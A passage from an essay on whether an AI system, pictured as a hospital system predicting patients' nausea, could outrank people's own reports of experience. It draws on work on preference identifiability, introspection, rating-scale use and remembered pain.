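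The system might become more accurate than the people it learned from, but that would be hard to establish without relying on their reports. Early thermometers earned trust partly by agreeing with people's sense of hot and cold, and people now trust them over that sense. But scientists can also compare different effects of heat, such as metal expanding, ice melting and water boiling, without asking anyone how warm they feel. Nausea has effects too, such as vomiting and refusing food, but we know how these relate to how bad it feels mostly from what people have said. The system might therefore find good evidence of a particular error that patients share, but it could not show that there were no others.

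New drugs produce new feelings, so the system also could not be sure that its predictions were still correct if it stopped collecting reports. This is a practical reason to keep asking some patients, but if checking its predictions were all that mattered, the system could ask only one in a hundred.

### Feelings and the way people report them

A patient who rates their sickness a 7 may feel very sick and describe it plainly, or feel slightly sick and exaggerate. The difference lies in the patient's reporting function, the usually unknown rule by which a person turns a feeling into words or a number. A system could predict the 7 perfectly even if it could not distinguish between these patients.

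Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar result about preferences. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, p(R). They ask whether an observer could work out R from complete knowledge of that behaviour alone.

Even a system that predicts a person's behaviour perfectly could not work out from that behaviour alone what the person wants, because any reward function fits the behaviour if we choose the right planner, meaning the process that turns wants into actions. For example, the planner might produce exactly this behaviour whatever the person wants. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. And for any sensible explanation there is another, about as simple, on which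 the person wants the opposite and is consistently terrible at getting it. A machine that acted on the wrong explanation could do enormous harm even if it predicted everyone perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to reports of experience. Let e be a patient's experience and f their reporting function, so that the report is f(e). Suppose a reversible rule g changes every experience, and the reporting function changes to undo it. The experience is now g(e), the reporting function is f(g⁻¹(·)), and every report stays the same. The rule might halve the intensity of every feeling, or even swap good feelings for bad ones, so that patients who say "unbearable" feel wonderful. Nobody believes this, but the reports alone cannot rule it out. A patient who adds "I do tend to exaggerate" doesn't settle the matter, because that is another report the system had predicted. Brain scans don't solve the problem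 by themselves either, since researchers rely on reports to interpret them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine inferring people's preferences needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot get from observation alone. They note that people often judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, which suggests that people share such assumptions. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* raises the related problem of how designers could tell whether a pattern of activity inside the machine stands for human flourishing or for a person saying the words "human flourishing". The hospital system might predict very accurately when patients will say "I'm comfortable" without being able to tell which of them are comfortable.

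So predicting what people say about their feelings is not the same as knowing what they feel. That distinction matters, but it doesn't quite answer the redundancy objection, because hearing an answer the system had foreseen would leave it as uncertain as before. The case for people's authority is stronger for the assumptions that connect words to feelings, for instance that patients who say they are in agony usually are. The system might predict which assumptions people would endorse, but it would still need a reason to accept them, and if it accepted them because people endorse them, it would be deferring to people.

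### A claim to be asked

People may have a claim to be asked about their own experience even if a system would learn nothing from their answers. If a polling company could predict every vote, we would still hold the election. An election shows officials what people want, but it also gives someone the right to govern, which a forecast cannot do. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that a patient would consent to an operation still has to ask.

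*Automatic Authorities* (2024) defends a principle of this kind about power in general, including power that people exercise through AI. It matters whether those in charge pursue the right purposes in the right way, and also whether they are the right people to be in charge. Unless they are, the paper argues, people cannot be collectively self-determining.

Even Raz accepted that acting on one's own understanding is sometimes more important than getting things right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a team of government psychologists might pick better friends for Alf than he would, but it would still be better for him to choose. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects to Raz's whole approach. He argues that someone doesn't gain authority over people just because they would act better by following that person's directives. A client might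 do better by following a financial adviser's every instruction, but the adviser has no standing to demand it. The hospital system's accuracy wouldn't give it that standing over patients either.

This seems to me the best reply to the redundancy objection, because it would hold even if the report's weight fell to zero.

The patient's claim to be asked does less to settle what the patient feels. The encyclopedia distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical ones, whose judgements are reasons to believe. Being asked does not make a patient's rating more accurate, just as winning an election does not make a government's policies wise. The system could respect the claim and still believe that the nausea was a 4. But the answer must be able to change what happens, so a hospital that asks everyone and then follows its predictions regardless has not respected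 the claim. Patients can also waive the claim, and many would rather sleep than be asked.

### Proposals that come close

Few proposals would base an AI's aims on reports of experience. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* comes closest. Conitzer considers an AI that far exceeds people intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human, and suggests that alignment work might then have to focus on this one shortcoming. People might keep supplying first-personal information, or might be able to supply enough of it at the start. Conitzer does not say how they would do either.

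*Alignment Objective Framed in Experiential Terms*, an essay on the philosophy website The Unfinishable Map, argues that AI should aim at the quality of people's experience instead of satisfying their preferences, partly because an AI without consciousness cannot grasp what people's choices mean to them. A companion piece, *Experiential Alignment*, lists eight dimensions of experience to aim at, including valence on a scale from −1 to +1 and suffering on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that got these numbers from people's reports would face the identification problem again.

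The off-switch game belongs to a better-known family of proposals, called assistance games, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning what they are. Assistance games differ from experiential authority in aim and evidence. To help the patient who puts a daughter's wedding ahead of comfort, the machine doesn't have to work out how either treatment feels. It gives what the patient says about nausea no special standing, and treats it as evidence about preferences, along with everything else the patient does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which defends assistance games, argues that people have no incentive to lie to a machine built to satisfy their preferences. It also acknowledges that a person and a machine with the same tastes may decide differently if they believe different things about the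 world.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) depends less directly on what people actually say. It would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. A patient's complaint would matter only to the extent that this improved version of the patient would stand by it, and nobody can ask that version whether they would.

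Conitzer imagines a similar case in which humans take the AI's place and serve ants. A council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do. It gave up asking them long ago, and its members disagree about how to interpret the little the ants can communicate. Conitzer suggests that the council might end up maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, which would reflect the council's view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants wanted. Similarly, if people had not chosen to have their experiences optimised, a system that did so could be following its own view of what is good for them more than what they wanted, however carefully it listened to their reports.

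## How well do people know their own current experience?

How much weight a patient's report deserves as evidence depends partly on how often people misjudge their own experience, and philosophers disagree about that.

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that most people make large mistakes about the basic features of their experience, even when they are calm, attentive and in no hurry. His main cases are emotion, the edges of vision, and thinking. He accepts that people have some awareness of their experience and would be worse off without it. His view is still nearly the reverse of Descartes's, which was that people know their own minds better than anything outside them.

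### Emotion, vision and thought

Most people hesitate when asked whether joy always feels the same, whether it is in the head, in the chest, or nowhere in particular, or whether anger feels like anything beyond a pounding heart and tense muscles. They could say at once how many wheels a car has. When Schwitzgebel attends to an emotion, the feeling itself seems unclear to him, so he denies that people know their emotions perfectly well and lack only the words, as a driver might know the exact shade of their car but be unable to name it.

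He also describes an outright error. When his wife says that he seems angry about doing the dishes again, he considers this honestly and finds no anger, but she is right, because she reads his face better than he introspects. Ramm (2016), in *Dimensions of Reliability in Phenomenal Judgment*, points out that the anger may not have been conscious at that moment, or that her remark may have caused it.

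People may also hesitate because the feeling itself is mixed. Bayne suggests in *Introspective Insecurity* that boredom, anxiety and irritation may blend into one another, so that the question of which one a person is feeling has no clear answer. A patient who can't say whether the trouble is nausea or dread might be accurately describing a mixture.

The case of vision is harder to explain away. Most people say that a wide area in front of them, perhaps a square foot of desk, looks sharp all at once. Schwitzgebel borrows a test from Dennett in which a person draws a playing card without looking at it, stares straight ahead, and slowly brings the card in from the side at arm's length. People are astonished by how close to the centre it must be before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye picks out fine detail only within a degree or two of the centre of gaze, an area about the size of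 a thumbnail at arm's length.

That shows what people can see, but the brain might fill in the rest so that everything still *looks* sharp. So Schwitzgebel asks people to attend to the areas they are not looking at. Most conclude that these are blurry and that they were wrong before. He suspects that they had looked straight at the stapler, then the pen, and inferred that the whole desk was sharp at the same time. A shortage of words doesn't explain this, since they give two very different descriptions and take the first one back. If the second description is the mistaken one, they have still misjudged what seeing is like, even after thinking carefully about it.

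Bayne replies that the mistake is in people's general belief about their vision. During the card test they correctly report that the card isn't clear, and this report exposes the error. The argument therefore relies on what people say about a particular experience while they are having it. Ramm adds that people may have been correctly describing ordinary vision, in which the eyes jump several times a second. If Bayne is correct, the hospital should trust answers to "How sick do you feel right now?" more than answers to "What is this treatment like?"

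Schwitzgebel's third case comes from a 2002 summer seminar for philosophers of mind. The participants spent a week on whether thinking has a feel of its own, apart from the images, inner speech and emotions that go with it. At the end, 17 said that it does and eight said that it doesn't, though all of them had a week of their own thinking to examine. Schwitzgebel argues that if introspection were as good as eyesight, they would have agreed as easily as they agreed that there was a table in the room. Both sides could be right about themselves only if people with similar brains and behaviour have radically different inner lives, and he notes that other human features, such as feet and livers, vary only within limits.

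Bayne also doubts that people differ so much. He thinks the two sides may have meant different things by "phenomenal consciousness", with one side using it only for sensations and the like. If so, the philosophers disagreed about what a term means, which makes this the weakest of the three cases.

### Dreaming in black and white

In 1942 the American psychologist Middleton published a survey of 277 college students, 70.7% of whom said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel (2001), in *Do People Still Report Dreaming in Black and White?*, asked 124 students in California the same question, only 17.7% said so. Earlier writers, from Aristotle to Freud, had assumed that people dream in colour. The belief in black-and-white dreams seems to have spread when film was black and white, then faded as colour film replaced it.

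In *Do We Dream in Color?*, Schwitzgebel, Huang and Zhou (2005) asked three groups of Chinese students about colour in their dreams. The groups had grown up with different amounts of colour television and film.

| Group | Regular access to colour film or TV before age 11 | See colours in dreams at least occasionally |
|---|---|---|
| California college students, 2001 | 100% (assumed) | 80.9% |
| Students at a leading Chinese university | 76.1% | 52.2% |
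| Students at a provincial Chinese university | 46.9% | 38.7% |
| Rural Chinese high school students | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Middleton's students, 1942 | 0% (assumed) | 29.3% |

Everyone in these surveys had words for colours, so difficulty in describing dreams can't explain the pattern. Either the groups dream differently or many people are wrong about their own dreams. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think it very unlikely that dreams lost their colour and then regained it. People in the 1940s saw colour all day, and when Americans described particular dreams, they used colour words about as often in the middle of the century as at the end.

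Other evidence is harder to interpret. Murzyn's *Do we only dream in colour?* (2008) found that people who had black-and-white media before colour reported more greyscale dreams, in diaries as well as questionnaires. So films may have changed some people's dreams and not just their reports, though a diary could contain the same mistake as a questionnaire. Hitoshi Okada and colleagues ran similar surveys in Japan in 1993 and 2011. People in their twenties and thirties in 1993 mostly reported dreaming in colour, but the same generation reported much less colour in 2011, after nearly two more decades of colour television. The idea that dream reports follow the media doesn't predict that drop. However, the survey asked only how often colour occurred, so these people may just have remembered fewer dreams.

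Dream reports are also memories, usually of something hours old, so we can learn less from them about a patient who is describing nausea while feeling it. But within each group in the Chinese study, a student's own history with colour media made no detectable difference to these reports. Schwitzgebel and colleagues infer that students were repeating what people around them believed about dreams. Similarly, if everyone on a hospital ward says that the nausea comes in waves, a new patient may say so without checking whether theirs does.

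### Is introspection worse than eyesight?

Smithies (2013), in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, grants for the sake of argument that people often get their experience wrong. Suppose pranksters threaten someone with a red-hot poker and then touch their neck with an ice cube. The victim thinks they feel burning pain, but they actually feel cold. Smithies says that the victim's experience gives them every reason to believe that they feel cold, but they don't use that evidence. Eyesight can go wrong in another way, because a convincing hallucination gives someone a good reason to believe something false. An experience can't be misleading evidence about itself, because the evidence and the thing it is evidence of are the same.

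If that is right, patients always have the best possible evidence about their nausea. But the hospital system receives only their interpretation of that evidence, and Smithies accepts that people may sometimes be unable to use it. His view supports asking again, more carefully, when an answer seems odd, but not assuming that the first answer was correct.

Schwitzgebel says he is surer of the stacks of paper on his desk than of his experience of looking at them. Ramm doesn't dispute that people may make more mistakes about experience than about the world, but argues that the mistakes have the same sources:

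- **Attention.** People can fail to notice their own bad mood, but they can also fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game.
- **Working memory.** People can keep only about four items in mind at once. They describe the shifting patterns behind closed eyelids badly, and would do no better with a fireworks display.
- **Concepts.** A teacher can point at something turquoise to teach a child the word. Nobody can switch on a child's jealousy to teach that one, so people learn to classify their feelings less finely than colours.

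This account also predicts that people are most likely to be right about an experience when it is intense and steady, they are attending to it, and they have a concept for it. Severe nausea an hour after a dose meets these conditions, while a faint unease on a busy afternoon meets hardly any of them.

The conditions also vary between people. Ramm discusses alexithymia, in which people have trouble identifying and describing emotions. Some people with alexithymia feel little, but others have emotions and can't tell whether they are angry, sad or anxious. The hospital system would be right to give a patient in the second group less authority about which emotion they feel, but their alexithymia isn't a reason to doubt that they feel bad.

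Bayne mainly objects that Schwitzgebel generalises from hard cases. Schwitzgebel admits that it is difficult to go badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright colour in the centre of vision, though he is less sure about mild pains, which people can confuse with itches. He replies that judging introspection only by the clear cases "rigs the game". Bayne answers that judging it only by the hard ones does too. He thinks some kinds of experience are easy to know about and others aren't, so a single verdict on introspection would be a mistake.

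Bayne explains the difference by whether a person can also make a matching judgement about the world. Someone who reports seeing red while looking at a tomato is also ready to say that the tomato is red, and each judgement supports the other. Someone who merely imagines a tomato has no such support. Neither does a patient who reports nausea or dread, which is a problem for the hospital. Intense nausea still seems easy to recognise, so this can't be the full explanation, and Bayne doesn't claim that it is. But it is a reason for caution about mild feelings, because patients have neither intensity nor an outside object to help them recognise these.

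### Reasons and causes

People do worse when they explain their preferences. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 40% preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left, yet nearly everyone denied that position had mattered. The study concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible cause. But Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their current sensations, and know more about their own emotions than observers do.

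Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) discovered a related effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once on only 13% of these trials. Including trials where people later said they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26%. Many gave reasons that could not have been their original ones. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any.

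In 2010 Hall, Johansson and colleagues tested whether people notice when a taste or smell they have chosen is swapped for another. Shoppers in a supermarket sampled two jams or two teas, chose one, and were asked to sample it again and explain their choice. The experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the jars, so the shoppers were given the one they had rejected. They detected at most a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

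This comes closer to felt quality, but it still doesn't show that anyone was wrong about the taste in their mouth. A shopper could know exactly how the grapefruit jam tasted and have lost track of how the other one had tasted, or of which they had preferred. That could matter a good deal in the hospital. A patient who has had both treatments may be right about each one at the time and still get the comparison wrong afterwards. (How well people remember experiences is the subject of the next section.)

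### Beepers and better questions

If people's mistakes come partly from general beliefs, old memories and poor attention, asking them about single moments soon afterward should help. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has done this since the 1970s. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random a few times a day. At each beep, they note what they were experiencing just before it. Within about a day, an interviewer questions them at length about those moments only, trying not to suggest answers and steering them away from theories about themselves. Participants repeat this over several days, and Hurlburt treats the first day mostly as practice.

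The results often surprise the participants. Someone who says they talk to themselves in their head all day may find inner speech in very few of their samples. Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) sampled 30 students and found inner speech in about a quarter of the moments and thinking without words or images in about a fifth. The second finding supports the 17 philosophers over the eight.

A surprised participant has changed their mind, but their new opinion isn't necessarily more accurate than the old one. Hurlburt, Ben Alderson-Day and colleagues (2016) used the beeper with five people in a brain scanner. A brain area involved in hearing became more active when inner speech arose spontaneously, but less active when the researchers told people to produce it. So the beeper reports seem to pick out something real that an ordinary laboratory task would miss. But the study was tiny, and it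 didn't compare trained with untrained reporters.

Better evidence comes from mental imagery, one of Schwitzgebel's favourite examples of bad introspection. Ramm cites experiments in which Joel Pearson, Rosanne Rademaker and Frank Tong (2011) had people imagine a coloured pattern and rate how vivid it was, and then showed a different pattern to each eye. People usually see only one of the two patterns at a time, and they are more likely to see one they have just imagined. The more vivid people said their image was, the more often they saw that pattern, so their ratings contained information about the image. Rademaker and Pearson (2012) found that practice made people's ratings more accurate without making their imagery any stronger.

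Careful questioning can also reduce choice blindness. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but in some trials an interviewer first helped people recall, step by step, how they had made their choice. With this help, people detected the switch 80% of the time.

In 2007 Schwitzgebel saw no robust scientific support for the hope that training corrects poor introspection, though he thought the work on meditation was promising. The imagery results have since made that hope more reasonable for at least one kind of judgement. But history supports his doubt, because psychologists in several laboratories around 1900 relied on introspection by experienced observers and still disagreed about whether thought without images exists. Training can improve people's attention, but it can also teach them their trainer's beliefs.

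### Where people have most authority

Few of these experiments deal with whether an experience feels good or bad, which is what the hospital most needs to know. Ramm thinks people reliably report broad features such as pleasantness and intensity, and some physical evidence supports this. When Peter Lang and colleagues (1993) showed people a range of pictures, the muscle that draws the eyebrows together was more active the more unpleasant people said a picture was. Their palms also sweated more at pictures they called more arousing. If people mostly invented their reports, the reports would not match their bodily responses like this. Expectation can still distort such judgements, as in the ice cube prank. But the victim is wrong mainly about how bad the sensation is and what kind it is, since the cold was mildly unpleasant too.

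The table grades patients' authority about an experience they are having now, assuming that they are sincere and free to speak.

| What the report is about | Case for authority | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an experience is present ("I feel sick") | Strong if it is intense, moderate if it is faint | Even Schwitzgebel finds vivid pains hard to doubt, but people can overlook mild moods such as irritation. |
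| Valence ("It feels bad") | Strong for clearly good or bad feelings, moderate for mild or mixed ones | Ratings of unpleasantness rise with frowning. There are few direct tests of error. |
| Intensity ("It's worse than an hour ago") | Moderate: better for large changes in one person than for exact levels or comparisons between people | Ratings of arousal rise with sweating, but the ice cube shows that fear can inflate a sensation. Number scales add problems of their own. |
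| Fine structure ("It's in my chest, and it comes in waves") | Weak without training, moderate with it for some features | People retract what they said about peripheral vision, and philosophers disagree about thought. Practice improves ratings of vividness. |
| Cause ("It's the new drug") | Weak: often no better than an onlooker's guess | Shoppers missed the effect of position, and people gave reasons for choices they had not made. |

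## What do ratings and memories of experience measure?

A system could talk with each patient at length, but to compare treatments across a hospital or serve billions of people, it would need answers it could add up, so most of the testimony it received would be ratings. A rating depends on both what the patient feels and their reporting function, which is how they turn that feeling into a number. No one can separate the two from ratings alone, so anyone who averages ratings has to make assumptions about the reporting function.

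Researchers usually make three assumptions about the function that relates feelings to ratings, any of which could be false. They assume that it is linear, so going from 2 to 3 is as big a change in feeling as going from 8 to 9. They assume that people share it, so two patients who both say 7 feel equally sick. They also assume that it stays fixed, so a patient who says 7 in March and 7 in June feels the same both times.

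### What ratings predict

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) checked people's ratings against what they did next. It used about 700,000 observations from yearly surveys in which tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health. The lower the rating, the more likely people were to move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital by the following year.

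In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a set of facts about the person, including income, education, marital status and number of children. Some of the margins were small. For house moves in Germany, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the facts explained 8.9%. The difference was larger for job changes in Britain, where the figures were 4.4% and 2.0%. The facts predicted hospital stays better in Britain and Australia, even though they included no measures of health.

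So people do not pick these numbers at random. The analysis also compared each person with their own average, which suggests that a patient whose nausea rating rises from 3 to 7 has probably got worse. But this method leaves out lasting differences between people by design. If one person always says 8 and another always says 5, we cannot tell from the study whether they feel different or just use the scale differently.

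Kaiser and Oswald also found that the chance of leaving fell in nearly a straight line as ratings rose. We can infer from this that ratings are linear in feelings only if we assume that the chance of leaving is too. The line could also be straight if each extra bit of misery raised the chance of leaving by more than the last bit did, and also took more points off the rating. Job satisfaction is also partly a judgement about the job, so these results are weaker evidence about ratings of a sensation like nausea.

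### Unequal steps

Suppose one drug lowers a patient's nausea rating from 9 to 7 and another lowers a different patient's from 4 to 1. The second drug does more good if all the steps on the scale are equal, but the first does more if the steps above 7 are twice as large as the others.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, set out to measure how unequal the steps are, and Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) revised the work with new data. Their index takes the gaps between neighbouring points on the scale and divides the standard deviation of those gaps by the largest it could be:

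C = SD(gaps) / maximum SD(gaps)

C is 0 if every gap is the same size and 1 if a single gap covers the whole scale. If the gap from 9 to 10 on a 0 to 10 scale were three times as large as each of the others, C would be about 0.17.

That is also roughly what they found. In April 2026 they asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to space the eleven numbers along a line to show how they had understood the scale. Among the 883 who passed the checks, the average C was 0.174. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal. This task relies on people knowing by introspection how they used the scale, but other methods gave broadly similar results. For example, when people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, C was 0.14. In the 2025 version, the methods all indicated that the steps were only mildly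 unequal, but they gave different results for which steps were larger.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing to find out how many could change sign if the steps between points on the rating scale were unequal. About 60% could if the steps were allowed to be any size that kept the numbers in order, and about 25% could if the steps were about as unequal as those people actually use. But hardly any could among the estimates that were statistically significant at the 5% level and that the papers based their conclusions on.

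Respacing a rating scale can reverse which of two treatments looks worse on average only if the comparison between them differs from one part of the scale to another. Suppose that, whichever cut-off we choose, a larger share of patients on the first treatment than on the second rate their nausea above it. Then the first treatment looks worse on average however the scale is spaced. If the first treatment produces more 9s but also more 1s, which treatment looks worse depends on the spacing.

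The relative sizes of effects were much less certain. For instance, the amount of income that would make up for being unemployed varied substantially even when the steps between ratings were only mildly unequal. The hospital system could therefore be fairly confident about which treatment feels worse without knowing how much worse. This is a serious problem if it has to choose between relieving one patient's severe nausea and three patients' mild nausea.

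### One person's 7 and another's

Suppose patient A's rating equals the strength of the feeling, while patient B's rating is 2 plus half the strength. If A gives a rating of 7 and B gives a 6, A's feeling has a strength of 7 and B's has a strength of (6 − 2) / 0.5 = 8. B's feeling is stronger, although the ratings make A seem sicker.

Comparing each patient only with themselves doesn't fully solve this. Suppose A would be better off by 3 with the first treatment, and B would be better off by 4 with the second. A's ratings of the two treatments differ by 3, but B's differ by only 2 because B uses half as much of the scale. A system that added up ratings would choose the first treatment for the ward, although the second does more good. In general, such a system would favour people who use more of the scale.

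Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, try to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. They use calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate the same thing, such as how dark a grey circle is. If two people see the circle alike, any difference between their ratings must come from how they use the scale.

| | A's rating | B's rating |
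|---|---|---|
| Pale circle | 2 | 3 |
| Dark circle | 8 | 6 |
| Own nausea | 7 | 6 |

A rates the two circles 6 points apart and B rates them 3 points apart, so B's "stretcher" is 3/6, or 0.5. B's "shifter" is 3 − 0.5 × 2, which is 2. With these values, B's nausea rating converts to 8 on A's scale.

Benjamin and colleagues asked 18 such questions, nine about pictures and nine about short descriptions of a situation, such as how well someone remembers things. Their main sample was 3,358 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers estimated that 95% of stretchers fell between 0.4 and 1.6, so if the average person would report a change as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, one person might report it as 4 and another as 16. The correction also made people's ratings of their own height and weight agree better with their actual height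 and weight.

The method makes four main assumptions:

- Each person's ratings are a shifted and stretched version of everyone else's.
- People perceive the calibration items alike.
- They use the scale for their own wellbeing as they do for the calibration items.
- Their random errors are independent of one another and of how they feel.

The assumption about perception matters most here. If a circle looks darker to B than to A, the method treats this difference in experience as a difference in scale use and wrongly adjusts B's wellbeing rating for it. With circles, the most likely causes are eyesight and screen brightness. The risk is greater with described situations, because people may fill in missing details from their own lives. A depressed person might imagine a bleaker version of the same situation and rate it low, and the method would then adjust their own low wellbeing rating upwards.

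Calibration questions about circles therefore make it easier to believe that people perceive the circles alike, but harder to believe that they rate nausea the way they rate circles. Questions closer to nausea have the opposite problem. A hospital could ask every patient to rate the same dose of something mildly sickening, but the dose might actually make some patients sicker than others, and that difference is what the hospital wants to measure.

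Even if every assumption holds, the method only translates B's scale into A's, or into the average person's. In the example, B's feeling is 8 because A's ratings were assumed to equal A's feelings. If everyone's scale were bent in the same way, their answers to the calibration questions would match and the method would not detect the bend.

The corrections are also too rough to use on individuals. With 18 questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, while the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.38. Benjamin and colleagues advise correcting averages and other group statistics instead. The hospital system could perhaps use the corrections to compare the nausea of two groups, but it shouldn't tell B that their 6 is really an 8.

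Two economists who work on rating scales reviewed "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being" in November 2025 for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1*, called the paper's method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2*, was just as enthusiastic. According to The Unjournal's summary, Prati's main practical worry was that large surveys have room for only two or three calibration questions, and nobody knows how well the method works with so few.

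In later comments on the paper, Kaiser (2026) noted that the correction has only modest effects on most of the statistical relationships it was tried on, which is reassuring for research that ignores the problem. Kaiser also proposed a partial test of the assumption about perception: repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. If people perceive the items alike, the results should hardly change. The test would not detect a person who sees everything as a little darker.

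### Scales that drift

In many rich countries, average life satisfaction has stayed flat through decades of economic growth. This pattern is called the Easterlin paradox, after the economist Richard Easterlin, who argues that people get used to better lives and so feel no more satisfied than before, an effect known as the "hedonic treadmill". Others suspect "rescaling", in which people do feel more satisfied but expect more of a life before they give it the same rating.

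The same two explanations would apply to a patient who rates their nausea 5 in the first week of treatment and 5 again in the sixth, although the dose has doubled. The patient may have got used to the treatment, so that the nausea feels no worse. Or the nausea may feel much worse, and the patient now saves the high numbers for the worst nights. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, accept that the two explanations fit the same data and that no study has definitively distinguished between them.

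They do show what follows if rescaling is the right explanation. Their method compares the rating people gave in the past with the rating they now give to that same past. In the version for a scale that only shifts, which Prati and Senik (2024) presented in slides, corrected satisfaction in year t is

hₜ = rₜ + Σ (rₙ₋₁ − pₙ) − t·m

Here rₙ is the rating people give in year n, pₙ is the rating they give in year n to the year before, and m is the average amount by which memory understates the past. The sum runs from year 1 to year t. If the patient now says that the first week was really a 3, the scale seems to have moved by 2 points, and today's 5 would have been a 7 on the old scale. If memory typically understates past nausea by 1 point, today's 5 would have been a 6 instead.

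In American surveys from 1959 to 2008, average ratings stayed flat, but with the correction they rose substantially, roughly in step with national income. In Ukraine, average ratings were the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected ratings show that the Russian invasion did great harm. Prati and Senik also found that life events explain 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in corrected satisfaction as in the raw ratings, and that most people notice some change in what they mean by "0" and "10".

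This is reasonable evidence that some rescaling happens, but the size of the correction depends on m. Easterlin could attribute the whole gap to memory because he thought that people asked about their past satisfaction judge their past circumstances instead. Memory errors may also depend on how people feel now. Prati and Senik (2022) compared more than 60,000 people's earlier reports about their lives with their later memories, and found that those who were happy when asked to look back tended to remember being less happy before. Using a single average for m would not remove that error from any one person's answer.

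A system that relied on raw ratings might abandon something that was steadily improving people's lives because the ratings stayed flat, or fail to notice that their lives were getting worse.

### Pain at the time and pain in memory

In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had 154 patients rate their pain from 0 to 10 every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Afterwards the patients rated the total pain. These later ratings correlated strongly with the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The procedures lasted from 4 minutes to over an hour, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad.

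Kahneman later illustrated this with two of the patients. Pain peaked at 8 for both. One patient's procedure took 8 minutes and ended with the pain at 7, while the other's took 24 minutes and ended at 1. The second patient had far more pain in total but remembered the procedure as less bad.

In 2003 Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman published a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For about half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. On average, these patients rated the final moments at 1.7, compared with 2.5 for the others, and the whole experience at 4.4, compared with 4.9. They had the usual procedure plus some extra discomfort, but remembered it as less unpleasant. Over the next five years or so, they were also somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy.

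So a system trying to minimise remembered pain would add the extra minutes, while one trying to minimise the total of the minute-by-minute ratings would leave them out. The hospital's two treatments could pose the same problem. If patients fill in a form when they go home and say that the first treatment was harder to bear, this may be because its worst day came last, and daily ratings might favour that treatment.

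The ratings people give during pain seem to deserve more authority on how much it hurt than the ratings they give afterward. Patients give the momentary ratings while attending to an intense feeling, which is when introspection is at its best, and the later ratings nearly ignore how long the pain lasted. But adding up the momentary ratings treats twenty minutes at 2 as equal to five minutes at 8, which is right only if the steps on the scale are equal, zero means no pain, and pain simply accumulates over time. Zero is a natural starting point for pain, but researchers still need to find out which rating is neutral for wellbeing in general, as Kaiser mentions.

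Patients may also have good reasons to care about their memories. The pain lasts a few minutes, but they may remember it for years, and a bad memory may put them off an examination that could find a cancer early. A patient who would accept the extra minutes for a better memory need not be wrong about how much those minutes hurt. Neither set of ratings can show whether the better memory is worth the extra pain, so the system would have to explain the choice to patients beforehand and ask which they prefer.

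## Should an instrument ever outrank the person in pain?

Ratings and memories can both mislead, which is a reason to measure pain directly instead of asking about it. Pain specialists have long disagreed about how far measurement can replace asking. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) used to advise that if people regard an experience as pain, and describe it as they would pain from an injury, others should accept it as pain even if nobody can find an injury. In the notes to its current definition, from 2020, IASP says instead that a person's report of pain "should be respected".

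IASP's statement that a person's report of pain should be respected is weaker than McCaffery's rule that pain is whatever the patient says it is, because a doctor can take a report seriously, look into it, and still end up doubting it. But IASP adds that nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. If the hospital system found that a patient's sensory neurons were quiet, it couldn't conclude from this alone that the patient felt nothing.

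Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience* that self-report will always be the gold standard for measuring pain, although brain imaging can help explain how pain works. A gold standard is the measure researchers check other measures against. It can be quite inaccurate and still be the standard if they have nothing better.

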